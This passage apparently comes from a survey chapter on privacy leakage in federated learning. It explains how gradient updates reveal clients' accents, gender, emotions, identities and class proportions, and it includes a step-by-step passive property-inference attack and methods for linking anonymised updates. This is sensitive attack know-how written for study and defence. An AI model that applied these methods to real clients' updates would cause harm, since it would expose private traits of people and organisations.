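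Melis and colleagues tested this with a sentiment classifier trained on 1,412 reviews by students. After two passes over the data, they could infer the reviewers' gender with an AUC of 0.98. The classifier was not overfitting, since its accuracy on unseen reviews was high and still improving, so good generalisation did not prevent the leak. Some of the signal may have come from the model's embedding table, whose updates reveal which words are in each batch, instead of from features deeper in the network.

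### Errors and surprise

The second explanation is that a record's gradient grows with the model's error on it. Suppose two records have features of the same magnitude, and the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 for one and 0.4 for the other. The errors are −0.05 and −0.6, so the second record's gradient for the correct class's output weights is twelve times as large. If a model regularly does worse on speakers with a certain accent, the size of an update alone may reveal that a speaker has that accent.

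Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) measured a related effect in *A Quantitative Metric for Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*. They trained a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers and so no learned features, to predict from census records whether a person earns more than $50,000. They then estimated the mutual information between a batch of three records and its gradient, or how much one reveals about the other. The mutual information was highest in the first epoch (pass over the data), when every record was new to the model, and fell to a stable level as the model improved. It was also higher when one class heavily outnumbered the other. The study supports the mechanism but doesn't show how much it matters for property inference, because the model is tiny and the measure covers the whole batch rather than any particular property.

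### The federated speech study

*Personal Attribute Leakage in Federated Speech Models* (Al-Ali, Ghavamipour and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence for the second explanation. It studies speech recognisers that clients adapt to their own voices. The attacker is a passive server that has the shared model and the version a client returns after training on one utterance. To learn to recognise a property, the attacker trains copies of the shared model on public recordings with known speakers, then reduces each block of weights in a copy to its mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum. For one of the models, this turns 244 million weights into 1,916 numbers. The attacker averages these lists for each group, such as native and non-native speakers, and assigns a new client to the group whose average is closest.

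The tests covered three models: Wav2Vec2 and HuBERT, trained on 960 hours of audiobooks read by native English speakers, and Whisper, trained on 680,000 hours of speech in many languages. Each test was a choice between two groups of roughly equal size, so guessing is right about 50% of the time.

| Property | Speakers | Wav2Vec2 | HuBERT | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 18–24 or 35–44 | 70 | 100% | 97% | 94% |
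| Native or non-native accent | 200 | 100% | 80% | 93% |
| Dysarthria (a speech disorder) or none | 15 | 59% | 76% | 81% |
| Calm or angry | 24 | 52% | 67% | 83% |
| Happy or sad | 24 | 50% | 54% | 75% |
| Calm or fearful | 24 | 46% | 48% | 73% |
| Male or female | 200 | 64% | 63% | 46% |

Gender is easy to hear in a voice, yet it was the hardest property to infer from the weights. Al-Ali and colleagues argue that the shared models had been trained on many men and women but few speakers with foreign accents, so training on an unfamiliar accent causes a large, distinctive change in the weights.

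The researchers tested the idea on Wav2Vec2. With 15 training recordings per accent, the attack distinguished ten accents with at least 90% accuracy for each, on 20 new speakers per accent. After the researchers trained the shared model on 137 recordings of other speakers with these accents, accuracy was at most 20% for any accent, compared with 10% for random guessing. But the attack still worked on accents outside the ten. With six training recordings and 14 test speakers for each, it identified Japanese, Polish and Macedonian accents perfectly, and its F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) for Italian and German were 0.87 and 0.82.

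The cause of the drop from 90% to 20% is uncertain. All the speakers in the accent collection read the same English text, so the 137 recordings also taught the model that text. That would shrink every speaker's updates, whatever their accent. The result on the five new accents would rule out this explanation if it came from the model trained on the 137 recordings, but Al-Ali and colleagues do not specify which version they used. They also do not say whether the attacker rebuilt its averages from the new shared model. An attacker who kept the old averages would do badly for a reason unrelated to surprise.

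Gaps in the training data alone can't easily explain the main results either. Whisper's 680,000 hours of speech almost certainly include many men aged 18 to 44, yet its updates revealed the age group of such men 94% of the time. Of the three models, Whisper had by far the most varied training data, but its updates revealed emotion and dysarthria most often.

The samples are small. The gender and accent tests used 50 speakers each, and random guessing on 50 speakers scores between 36% and 64% about 19 times in 20, so the gender results are compatible with no leakage. The emotion tests used 48 recordings each, and the age test left out everyone between 25 and 34. Each client also trained on a single utterance, whereas a phone would normally train on many recordings of the same person. Those recordings would share the speaker's accent but not the words, which might make the accent easier to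 detect.

### Gender in other speech models

Two other studies did find gender in the updates of speech models. Feng, Hashemi and colleagues (2021), in *Attribute Inference Attack of Speech Emotion Recognition on Federated Learning*, trained small networks from scratch to recognise emotions. They used one of three collections of acted speech as the clients' private data and the other two as the attacker's shadow data. Their attack inferred the speaker's gender correctly 73% to 97% of the time under FedSGD and 70% to 94% under FedAvg, depending on the collection and how they represented the speech.

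The setting of *Retrieving Speaker Information from Personalized Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (Mdhaffar, Bonastre and colleagues, 2021) is closer to that of Al-Ali and colleagues, because it also starts with a trained speech recogniser. The recogniser had learned from 200 hours of TED talks by 880 speakers, and Mdhaffar and colleagues adapted it to each new speaker with five minutes of speech. They then sorted the adapted models into two clusters by the weights of a single layer, without using gender labels. For the best layer, the clusters matched the speakers' gender with 96% purity. About 72% of the speakers were men, so the advantage is roughly 0.86.

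A model trained on hundreds of TED speakers is probably familiar with both male and female voices, so familiarity does not reliably hide a property. Two differences may explain why Al-Ali and colleagues found so little. Their clients trained on one utterance instead of five minutes of speech, and their attack kept only four numbers per block of weights. These numbers measure the size and spread of the weights but not which weights changed, so the attack is much better at detecting large updates than patterns. The gender result may therefore be due more to the attack's limits than to a lack of information in the updates.

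### How the two explanations fit together

The two explanations are compatible because a gradient entry is a product of the error and the features. The error sets the size of a record's contribution, and the features largely set its pattern. A property shows in the gradient if it changes either one, as long as the error is not close to zero.

Neither surprise nor learned features alone explains all the evidence. If only surprise mattered, properties common in the training data would not leak, but gender does, and so did sunglasses in the experiment of Melis and colleagues. If only features mattered, training the speech recogniser on 137 accented recordings should not have hidden the accents, since a model that has learned about accents should separate them at least as well as before. Smaller errors on those accents would explain the drop in leakage, though the doubts about the speech experiment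 apply here too.

Together, these explanations also imply that people whose kind of data is missing from the training set are the most exposed. The model makes larger errors on their data, and Song and Shmatikov's classifiers trained on a single race show that a model's features can separate groups it has never seen. In a speech system, for example, this would apply to someone with a rare accent who joins after the model has trained mostly on native speakers.

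The effect of training time fits this combined view, since the errors shrink but do not vanish, and the features remain. *Quantifying and Localizing Usable Information Leakage from Neural Network Gradients* (Mo, Borovykh and colleagues, 2021) measured how strongly gradients revealed properties of face photographs over 100 epochs. Leakage fell during roughly the first 20 epochs, while the model was improving quickly, and then stayed about level.

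### Where in the network a property shows

To compare layers, Mo and colleagues needed a measure of how much a gradient reveals about a property. Mutual information assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power. By that standard, processing data can never make them more informative, although it can make a property much easier for a real attacker to find. The researchers therefore used usable information, which depends on the kinds of classifiers that the attacker can train. For a property p and a gradient g, it is

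average of −log₂ q₀(p) − average of −log₂ q(p | g)

Here q₀(p) is the probability that the attacker assigns to the true answer without the gradient, and q(p | g) is the probability that the best available classifier assigns to it with the gradient. For a yes/no property that half the batches have, the first term is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If the classifier always assigns the true answer a probability of 0.9, the second term is 0.15 bits, and the gradient contains 0.85 bits of usable information, though a better classifier may find more.

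The second measure compares gradients directly, without an attacker. Mo and colleagues computed a layer's average gradient for data with the property and for data without it. They treated each average as a matrix and measured the angles between the spaces that the two matrices span. Larger angles mean that the layer's gradients depend more on the property.

They applied both measures to three image classifiers and a text classifier. Usable information rose through the convolutional layers, peaked at the first fully connected layer and declined towards the output. The second measure peaked at the first or second fully connected layer. The first fully connected layer is often the largest, so they also compared equal numbers of gradient entries from each layer and got the same result. They scaled each model's results to its own maximum, so the curves cannot be used to compare how much different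 models leak.

A likely reason for the peak is how gradients form. A convolutional layer's gradient blends the patches of an image, while a fully connected layer's gradient has a separate column for each feature. Features closer to the output increasingly describe the label and little else.

The results of Feng and colleagues fit this pattern because their network has only fully connected layers, so its first layer is also its first fully connected one. Almost all of the leakage came from that layer, and an attack on it alone did as well as one on the whole update. Mo, Borovykh and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-wise Characterization of Latent Information Leakage in Federated Learning*, also found the highest risk in the first layer of a fully connected network. The input to the first layer is the client's data, which for Feng and colleagues was measurements of the speech signal, so some properties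 can leak without the network having learned any feature for them.

Which layers reveal a property also depends on the property. In the earlier study by Mo and colleagues, hair colour and glasses affected the first fully connected layer more than gender did, while gender had a strong effect on the next layer. Mdhaffar and colleagues found information about gender in the first five of their speech recogniser's 13 layers, and about the speaker's identity mainly in layers 5 to 9. Al-Ali and colleagues could infer age from any layer of Wav2Vec2, but emotion and dysarthria were easier to infer from certain middle and late layers than from the whole model.

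### Properties that do not show

Melis and colleagues could not detect every property they looked for. In one experiment, three to five participants trained a gender classifier with FedAvg, and photographs of one person made up 80% of one participant's data. The attack detected two of the faces they tried (faces 1 and 3) but missed two others (faces 2 and 4). The researchers suggest that the model may not have separated the features of the missed faces from the rest.

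Their active attack, in which the adversary also trains on the property, supports this suggestion. The property was the presence of face 4. As the adversary gave more weight to recognising it, the features of face 4 clustered more tightly and the AUC rose. The active attack used a single batch and two parties, so it does not prove why the FedAvg attack failed, but it shows that a property is easier to detect when the model separates it better.

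A property can also disappear from the gradient when errors cancel. Suppose the man in sunglasses from the earlier example shares a batch with a woman in sunglasses. Her features are (1, 3), and the model gives her a 0.3 probability of being male. Her error on the "male" output is 0.3, so her row of the gradient is (0.3, 0.9). The average of the two rows is (−0.15, 0), which no longer reveals the sunglasses in this layer. Exact cancellation is unlikely in a real network with many features and layers, but partial cancellation will weaken the signal in a mixed batch.

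In other cases, the update contains the information but the attacker's method misses it. Mdhaffar and colleagues tried to decide whether two adapted models belonged to the same speaker. They report the equal error rate, which is the error rate when false matches and missed matches are equally common. Guessing gives 50%. Comparing the weights directly gave about 48%, but first training a network to extract speaker characteristics from the weights reduced the rate to 9%. Tomashenko, Mdhaffar and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Attacks for Automatic Speech Recognition Acoustic Models*, reached 1% to 2% by examining how the adapted models behave on a separate set of recordings. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that an update is safe.

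## How a client property is inferred from updates

To tell whether a batch has some property, an adversary has to know what updates look like with and without it. Anyone who holds the shared model can find out by computing gradients on their own data. In the 2019 attack by Melis and colleagues, the adversary trains a classifier on such gradients and applies it to the victim's update. Most later attacks use the same approach.

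### The passive attack step by step

The adversary is a participant with shadow data, part of which has the property. The shadow data must contain the same classes as the victim's data but can otherwise be unrelated to it. To find out whether the photographs behind a gender classifier show people in sunglasses, for example, the adversary collects other photographs of men and women, some in sunglasses and some not. In every round, the adversary then goes through three steps:

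1. Save the shared model that arrives from the server.
2. Compute its gradient on a shadow batch with the property and on a shadow batch without it, and store both gradients with the right label.
3. Take part in the training as usual, and isolate the other clients' combined update by subtraction when the next model arrives.

Once there are enough labelled gradients, the adversary trains a classifier to distinguish gradients from batches with the property from gradients from batches without it. For each observed update, the classifier estimates the probability that the batch behind it had the property. To judge the victim's whole dataset, the adversary averages these estimates over all rounds.

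A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, which is far too many for a simple classifier. Melis and colleagues therefore compressed it by max pooling, which cuts the gradient into short blocks and keeps only the largest number in each. The gender classifier from the previous section, whose last layer receives one feature for the jaw and one for a dark band across the eyes, shows how this works. Its gradient has a row for the "male" output and a mirror-image row for the "female" output. The adversary computes it on four shadow photographs and pools the entries in pairs:

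| Shadow photograph | "Male" row | "Female" row | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man in sunglasses | −0.6, −0.9 | 0.6, 0.9 | −0.6, 0.9 |
| Woman in sunglasses | 0.3, 0.9 | −0.3, −0.9 | 0.9, −0.3 |
| Man without | −0.6, 0 | 0.6, 0 | 0, 0.6 |
| Woman without | 0.3, 0 | −0.3, 0 | 0.3, 0 |

After pooling, each of the two photographs with sunglasses has 0.9 as one of its two numbers, and the other two photographs have nothing above 0.6. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes/no questions, can separate them by asking whether the first number is above 0.7 and, if not, whether the second is. A single weighted sum of the two numbers can't separate them, because the pair with sunglasses and the pair without have the same average, (0.15, 0.3). This may be one reason why Melis and colleagues got their best results on images with a random forest, in this case 50 decision trees that vote. On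 text, where the embedding layer had already revealed the words, a weighted sum was enough. Training one of these classifiers took less than a minute on average and did not need a graphics processor.

Later studies mostly change how the update is compressed. Al-Ali and colleagues reduced each block of weights to four summary numbers. *RESFL*, a 2025 framework for federated learning, tests its protection with a classifier that receives "meta-features" of each layer's update, namely its length, its balance of positive and negative entries, and the positions of its largest entries.

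When there are several other clients, the adversary sees only their combined update, so the gradients used to train its classifier must be combined in the same way. Melis and colleagues had the adversary simulate the training of all the honest clients on shadow data, with and without the property in one client's share, and trained the classifier to distinguish the resulting combined updates. The task becomes harder as the number of clients grows.

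### Results between two parties

Most of the 2019 experiments had only two parties, so the subtraction left exactly the victim's update. In the main experiment, the victim and the adversary each held half of a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people and trained a small image classifier together. Half of the victim's batches of 32 contained only photographs with the property, and the others contained none. The adversary had to identify which batches had the property. The table gives the AUC, with the correlation between the property and the task label in brackets.

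| Task being trained | Race: Black | Race: Asian | Sunglasses | Eyeglasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 1.0 (−0.005) | 0.93 (−0.018) | 1.0 (−0.025) | 0.94 (0.157) |
| Smiling | 1.0 (0.062) | 0.93 (0.047) | 1.0 (−0.016) | 0.97 (−0.083) |

Other tasks, such as predicting age, gave similar results. Over all 16 combinations of task and property, the AUC was between 0.91 and 1.0, and the correlations were between -0.16 and 0.16.

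The experiment's design helped the adversary. The shadow data were the other half of the victim's own collection, so they were about as similar to the victim's data as shadow data can be. The batches were also sorted so that either every photo in a batch showed sunglasses or none did, whereas a real photo library is mixed.

Melis and colleagues tested the attack on mixed batches by trying to detect particular people. Two parties trained a gender classifier on photographs of 100 people, and the adversary tried to detect one of five of them. In batches that included the target, that person's photographs made up between 10% and 90% of the batch. At 50%, the AUC was above 0.8 for three of the five faces, and it came close to 1 at higher shares. The attack was weaker for the other two faces. The adversary also needed other photographs of the target to run the attack.

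The results were stronger for reviews. Two parties trained a model to predict the score of Yelp reviews written by the site's ten most prolific reviewers. The adversary could tell whether a batch contained reviews by any given one of these authors with an AUC above 0.95, even when that author's reviews made up only 30% of the batch. With reviews of doctors, the adversary inferred the doctor's specialty almost perfectly. The most predictive words included "mental", "depression" and "sessions" for psychiatrists, and "pregnancy" and "delivery" for obstetricians. In a smaller collection of reviews by students, a model trained to recognise sentiment revealed whether the author came from Antwerp (AUC 0.93) and whether the review was truthful or deceptive (AUC 0.99).

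The attacks on Yelp reviews get the list of words from the embedding table. They could not do this where clients freeze the table or tie it to the output layer, as many current systems do. The photograph results do not depend on an embedding table.

### When a property first appears

Some federations train continuously, and clients add new data as they collect them. An adversary who scores each round's update for a property can then see when the property enters and leaves a client's data. Melis and colleagues trained a model to detect whether a photograph includes a young adult, while the adversary looked for photographs in which everyone was of the same gender, a step towards inferring relationships. These photographs appeared only between iterations 500 and 1,500 of 2,500, and the adversary's score clearly rose at the start of that period and fell at the end.

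The attack can also detect when a specific person appears in the victim's photographs. One person appeared during iterations 0 to 500 and 1,500 to 2,000, and another during 500 to 1,000 and 2,000 to 2,500. A separate classifier for each person gave its highest scores while that person was in the photographs, and a classifier for a third person, who never appeared, gave very low scores throughout. If someone first appeared just after the victim returned from a trip, an observer who knew about the trip could guess where the two had met. The time when someone's location data start to include visits to a certain kind of doctor could be similarly revealing.

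### A general form for these attacks

The 2019 attack infers the answer to a yes/no question about a batch. In 2024, Li and colleagues extended the idea to any hidden variable, *a*, that affects which records a client has. They defined the problem as a game, a format cryptographers use to state exactly what an attacker can see and what counts as success. Salem and colleagues also used games to define attacks on trained models. In their property inference game, a challenger tosses a coin to choose between two data distributions (say, one with 30% women and one with 60%), trains a model on data from the chosen one and gives the model to an adversary. The adversary wins by correctly guessing which distribution was chosen.

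In the game of Li and colleagues, the adversary receives gradients as well as the model:

1. The challenger draws a training set and sets the model's weights at random.
2. The challenger draws a secret value of *a* and then a batch of records that fit it.
3. In each round, the challenger computes the current model's gradient on that batch and reveals it, then trains the model for one pass over the training set.
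4. After r rounds, the adversary guesses *a* from the models and gradients. The adversary also knows the training method and has shadow data.

The kind of attack depends on whether *a* is a property that all records in the batch share, the fraction of records that have a property, or the person the records come from. The game simplifies the setting by leaving out federation and training one central model on the whole training set. The adversary sees gradients from single batches, as in FedSGD, with no local training.

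The adversary wants the probability of each value of *a* given a gradient g, written P(a | g), and estimates it by training a classifier on shadow gradients, with a new classifier for every round because the model keeps changing. The estimates from r rounds combine as follows:

log P(a | g₁, …, gᵣ) ≈ log P(a | g₁) + … + log P(a | gᵣ) − (r − 1) × log P(a) + C

P(a) is the prior, the probability of *a* before anyone sees a gradient. Each round's estimate already includes the prior, so adding r estimates counts it r times, and the subtraction removes the extra counts. C is the same for every value of *a*, so it does not affect which value is most probable.

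Suppose that 20% of batches in a federation come from intensive care, and that one client's updates in three rounds give probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 for intensive care. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the numbers, so the total for "intensive care" is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.2² = 1.5. The total for "not intensive care" is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.8² = 0.33. The combined probability of intensive care is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.33) = 0.82. No single round made intensive care more likely than not, but each raised it above the adversary's starting estimate of 20%. Averaging the three probabilities, as in the 2019 attack, gives 0.4.

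The formula assumes that the gradients are independent once *a* is known, which can't be quite true because the batch stays the same throughout the game. If the batch is unusual in a way that resembles intensive care, it will mislead the classifier in every round and make the total overconfident. Ten rounds also gave no better results than five when the adversary had only 100 shadow records. Li and colleagues suggest that the small gradients of a nearly trained model vary little, so the adversary needs more shadow data to interpret them, and the errors add up over the rounds.

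### Results on five datasets

Li and colleagues gave the adversary 1,000 shadow records and several rounds of gradients. Each batch had 16 records when the adversary inferred a property and 128 when it inferred the property's share.

| Data | Task | Property | Correlation with task | AUC, property | AUC, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (census records) | High income | Gender | −0.20 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
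| Health (patient records) | Mortality risk | Gender | −0.11 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| CREMA-D (speech) | Emotion | Gender | −0.01 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| CelebA (faces) | Smiling | High cheekbones | 0.69 | 0.999 | 0.95 |
| UTKFace (faces) | Age group | Ethnicity | −0.18 | 0.92 | 0.77 |

The CelebA scores are the highest, but they are the weakest evidence of unintended leakage because of the high correlation. The speech result is the most convincing. The score on patient records is lower because nearly a fifth of the patients have the gender "unknown", a group whose members probably have little else in common.

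Before these tests, the researchers deleted the gender column from the census and patient records, but gender could still be inferred from the updates. The AUC was 0.99 on the census records and 0.83 on the patient records, compared with 0.999 and 0.81 when the column was kept. A hospital that removes a sensitive column before training should therefore not assume that its updates no longer reveal that information, because the remaining columns are related to the missing one.

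The attack also needed little shadow data. On the census records, 100 shadow records were enough for an AUC of 0.92. Hospital staff, an insurer or a research group could easily collect that many, and a public dataset would work for many properties.

### Proportions and people

To infer a share, Li and colleagues divided the possible values into six bins: exactly 0, above 0 up to 20%, and so on up to 100%. Confusing neighbouring bins is a smaller mistake than confusing distant ones, and an ordinary classifier ignores the order. They therefore trained five yes/no classifiers, each of which estimates the probability that the true bin lies above a certain one. Suppose the five answers for a hospital's update are 0.95, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. The probability of each bin is the difference between neighbouring answers:

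| Share of patients with the property | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Above 0, up to 20% | 0.95 − 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 20% to 40% | 0.9 − 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.6 − 0.2 | 0.40 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.2 − 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 80% to 100% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The best guess is that the share is 40% to 60%, and there is a 70% chance that it lies between 20% and 60%. An AUC of 0.76 to 0.95 corresponds to this kind of result, which is usually enough to distinguish a hospital with few such patients from one with many, but not to recover the exact share.

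Identifying a person needs a different method, because the person behind an update is probably not among the people in the shadow data. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify shadow gradients by person, then removed its last layer so that it turns each gradient into a short list of numbers. Gradients from the same person should produce similar lists. The adversary has some data from each of several candidates, though not the records behind the observed update. It computes a gradient from each candidate's data and picks the candidate whose list is closest to the observed update's.

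With five candidates and batches of eight, the AUC was 0.89 on photographs of faces. On speech recordings it was 0.68, perhaps because the emotion model's input measurements contain little information about who is speaking. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the attack on faces identified the right person 28% of the time. With five candidates, 100 updates would give 28 correct identifications and about four false ones. If the same rates held for 1,000 candidates, there would be about 1,000 false identifications alongside the same 28 correct ones, so the attack is useful for choosing among a few suspects but not for searching a population.

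### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The 2019 and 2024 studies are now mostly of historical value because they trained small networks from random starting weights. The face and speech models of Li and colleagues had about 46,000 and 68,000 weights. Clients today often adapt a large trained model, and many send only an adapter. The 2025 tests on speech recognisers by Al-Ali and colleagues are closer to current practice, since their clients adapted trained models of up to 300 million weights.

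Several other recent studies examine LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapters, which clients send in much federated fine-tuning. *W2T* (2026) trained adapters on data chosen by facial features, bird traits or emotions, and found that a simple linear classifier could predict these attributes from an adapter's weights. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) describes a way to recover the subject area of the training data from the adapter alone, without needing a candidate dataset. The attacker can also recognise almost perfectly when two adapters come from the same data.

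*Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?* (2025) studies attacks that estimate a proportion in the training data, such as the share of patients with a certain condition in the data behind a medical chatbot. The attacker fine-tunes many shadow models on datasets with different known shares and learns how the frequencies of certain words in their output change with the share. The attacker then uses the frequencies of those words in the target model's output to estimate the share in its training data. This works because a model trained on more records of one kind uses their vocabulary more.

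These three studies examine models and adapters after complete training on a dataset, outside any federation. A client's update after one round reflects much less training. But a server that receives a client's fine-tuned model can run the same analyses on it, and unlike an outsider, it has the exact model the client started from.

Riya, Kotevska and Sun (2026), in *IntraShuffler*, tested a harder case, where clients add random noise to their updates and a trusted intermediary removes the senders' names. Each client chooses how much noise to add and tells the server the amount, so that the server can give noisier updates less weight. An honest-but-curious server can use this information in three stages. It first trains a network to remove noise, using pairs of clean and noisy gradients it generates. It then trains a classifier on data from a similar field to infer coarse traits of the client's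 data, such as the mix of classes. Finally, it links updates from different rounds with the most similar directions. The second stage reached an accuracy of 0.78.

The multi-round formula adds up evidence about one client, so the server must be able to link that client's updates to each other. Removing names is meant to prevent this linking, but if a client's data are unusual, its updates point in a similar direction each round and the server can still link them. The clients that chose the least noise are the easiest to link.

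Akarma, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, studied whether the operator of a network of connected cars could match updates to vehicles. In place of car data, they used motion-sensor recordings of 30 people doing six activities, divided among ten simulated clients. The server recorded the updates from the first eight rounds together with their senders and trained classifiers to recognise each client. On the updates from rounds 9 to 20, the classifiers were right almost 100% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

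This result is weaker than it looks because the researchers divided the recordings among clients by activity, not by person. One client had mostly walking, for example, and another mostly sitting, so the classifiers may have recognised a client's mix of activities without learning anything about how anyone moves. The attack also requires the server to know who sent each update in the first eight rounds. It is unclear why capping the length of the updates cut the accuracy to 13%. Akarma and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of differences in size, but their attacker had already rescaled every update to the same length.

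### What the adversary needs

All these attacks depend on the adversary's data. Melis and colleagues point out that shadow data are easy to find for general properties, such as the number and gender of the people in a photograph. They are much harder to find for a particular person or author, since the adversary needs photographs of that person or a good sample of that author's writing. Friends, relatives, employers and the police are therefore better able than strangers to target a particular person.

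An adversary can sometimes detect a person's participation without having the data used in training. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*, studied models in which many people share the lower layers and each has their own last layer, as a photo-tagging app on phones might. The adversary feeds photographs of one person into the shared layers and measures how similar the outputs are, because these layers tend to give similar outputs for data from someone they were trained on. The attack requires no shadow models or labelled reference data. An adversary with new photographs of the person could often tell whether that person's data had been used in training, and one with the actual training photographs did considerably better. Because the attack uses the shared model rather than one client's update, it can show that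 a person took part but not in which round.

In some fields, an attacker can use general knowledge of the field instead of shadow data. *DECIFR* (2026) describes a passive server that tries to recover chip designs from the updates of companies that train an image model together. The server has no data from the victims' designs, only a library of standard circuit layouts, which manufacturers include in their design kits.

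The clients' data also have to differ. In Li and colleagues' game, every record in the batch shares the property, and larger batches then make the attack stronger. In Melis and colleagues' tests with several clients, only the victim and the adversary had any data with the property. Real clients fall between this extreme and complete uniformity. A phone's data all come from one owner, so accent, age and home town are the same in every record. The patients of three hospitals in one city may differ so little that the updates reveal nothing specific to any one hospital. Strong results for clients with extreme data are therefore weak evidence of what leaks in federations where clients are alike.

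In a federation of more than two participants, an adversary may discover that the training photographs include a certain person without learning whose photographs they are, or whether one client or several hold them. Melis and colleagues describe two ways to identify the source. If the participants know each other, the adversary can ask which of them knows the person in the photographs. The second way uses timing. In one experiment, two parties trained a model for 250 rounds before a third joined with photographs of a certain person. The adversary's scores for that person immediately jumped from around 0 to almost 1, which pointed to the third party as the source. Melis and colleagues add that a leak can be harmful even without attribution, because the locations in a dataset, for example, can reveal people's addresses or religion.

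### Does a property of a dataset harm anyone?

Domingo-Ferrer argues that property inference may be a minor problem even when it works, because it causes neither of the two harms that database privacy researchers traditionally worry about. Identity disclosure links an anonymous record to a person, and attribute disclosure reveals a confidential fact about a particular person, such as their income or diagnosis. On this view, property inference yields only general facts, which may embarrass the model's owner. Domingo-Ferrer's examples, taken from well-known papers, are that a classifier trained on Google traffic, that a model's training images were noisy, and that an image generator learned mainly from pictures of white men.

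The argument is sound for a finished model that learned from the pooled data of many people. Domingo-Ferrer makes an exception for clients whose data concern one or a few people, such as a phone with its owner's health data. This exception covers the typical client in a cross-device federation, where nearly every client is a device with one main user. It also extends beyond health data. *FedMeNF* (2025), which presents a method for training models of three-dimensional objects, tested for leakage with clients who each had pictures of their own car. The attacker's classifier tried to predict from an image generated by a client's local model whether that client owned a sedan, an SUV or a coupe. Al-Ali and colleagues warn that an inferred speech disorder, combined with a device's network address or location, can be enough to identify a user.

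Some of the properties in the 2019 experiments were also facts about individuals, however many other people's data the client held. For example, one property was that a certain woman appears in someone's photographs, and another was that a certain man wrote the reviews.

For large clients, such as hospitals, a group statistic can support a confident guess about one person if the share of people with a property is extreme. Suppose distribution inference on a clinic's updates reveals to an outsider that more than 80% of its patients receive treatment for addiction. If the outsider knows that Ms Novak is a patient there, and nothing else about her, they can be more than 80% sure that she receives it too. An employer or insurer may act on that probability even though it is not a certainty.

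A fact about a group can also harm its members without anyone singling them out. *Whispers of Data* (2025), a paper on inferring how many examples of each class a client holds, notes that an attack on one participant reveals the preferences of a person or an institution, while an attack on all participants exposes the traits of groups and can lead to unfair decisions about them. For example, if a federation of clinics reveals that a disease is common in one small community, people there may have trouble finding jobs or insurance even if they are not ill.

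Organisations have their own reasons to keep such facts private. A bank, for example, may not want its competitors to know what share of its loans are in default. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) counts properties of a dataset as confidential when they relate to proprietary information that the owner doesn't want to share. *QuanText* (2026), which is about sharing collections of text, treats such properties as secrets in their own right. In *DECIFR*, which deals with chip designs, companies would lose valuable secrets through a leak even though no personal data are involved.

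The 2025 paper on combined attacks adds that such leaks can violate the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That seems true only when the leaked facts concern identifiable people, because the law protects personal data, not trade secrets. Domingo-Ferrer could therefore reply that a leaked default rate is a business problem rather than a privacy problem. But the business problem may matter more to a bank deciding whether to join a federation with its competitors.

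## Recovering class proportions, membership and whole examples

Besides side facts such as accents and sunglasses, an update reveals facts about the labels and records in a client's data. An observer may be able to estimate what share of the client's records belongs to each class, check whether a particular record is among them, or recover whole records without a candidate to check. Each of these exposes more than the one before. Recovering whole records is the hardest, and the evidence that it can be done is much stronger for text than for images.

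### Class proportions

In the last layer of a classifier, the gradient of a class's bias is the predicted probability minus the target, which is 1 only for records of that class. Averaged over a batch, this gives:

bias gradient of a class = average predicted probability of the class − share of records in the class

An observer who knows the average probability a model predicts for a class can find that class's share of the training examples by subtracting the class's bias gradient from that probability. Suppose a hospital trains a new model to sort X-rays into normal, pneumonia and tuberculosis. The untrained model gives each class a probability of about 0.33, so if the bias gradients are 0.13, −0.27 and 0.13, the shares are about 20%, 60% and 20%.

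Later in training, the predicted probabilities depend on the records, which the observer can't see, but the observer can estimate these probabilities from a few examples of each class. Suppose a model distinguishes bacterial from viral pneumonia, and on the observer's own X-rays it gives "bacterial" an average probability of 0.8 for bacterial cases and 0.3 for viral ones. If a share s of the hospital's cases are bacterial, the average predicted probability is 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s), and the bias gradient is that average minus s, or 0.3 − 0.5s. A gradient of −0.1 then means s is 0.8.

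This estimate becomes less reliable as the model improves. If the two averages are 0.98 and 0.02, the gradient is 0.02 − 0.04s, which hardly changes with s. An error of 0.01 in the observer's estimate of the average prediction shifts the inferred share by 2 percentage points in the earlier example and by 25 here. Class proportions therefore leak most in the early rounds, or when a model still predicts poorly on a client's kind of data.

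Under FedAvg, the change in a bias is the sum of errors from many local steps, and the observer never sees the intermediate models that made those errors. The observer can, however, simulate the local steps. The attack in *Whispers of Data* creates virtual clients that resemble the victim, records how training changes their performance on each class, and learns to predict the class proportions from these changes.

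Class proportions can be sensitive even when no personal data are involved. In a test of federated intrusion detection for oilfields, the aggregator tried to infer the mix of attack types each site had recorded from that site's update. This information would show how each site has been targeted, and perhaps which attacks its detectors rarely see. The rank correlation between the inferred and true mixes was 0.81, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The aggregator could therefore tell common attack types from rare ones, but this result does not show that it knew their exact shares.

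The correlation fell to 0.00 when the aggregator held only one server's secret share of each update. Secret sharing splits a number into parts that look random on their own. For example, a client could split 0.13 into 5.41 for one server and −5.28 for another. The aggregator has nothing to analyse unless the two servers cooperate.

The federation does not need this information, since the averaging formula uses only each client's total number of records.

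### Whether a record was there

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2019) developed an early membership test based on gradients in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training records, so their gradients end up smaller than those of similar records the model has never seen. The attacker computes the candidate record's gradient, its loss and the outputs of the network's layers. A classifier trained on records whose membership the attacker knows then predicts from these values whether the candidate is a member.

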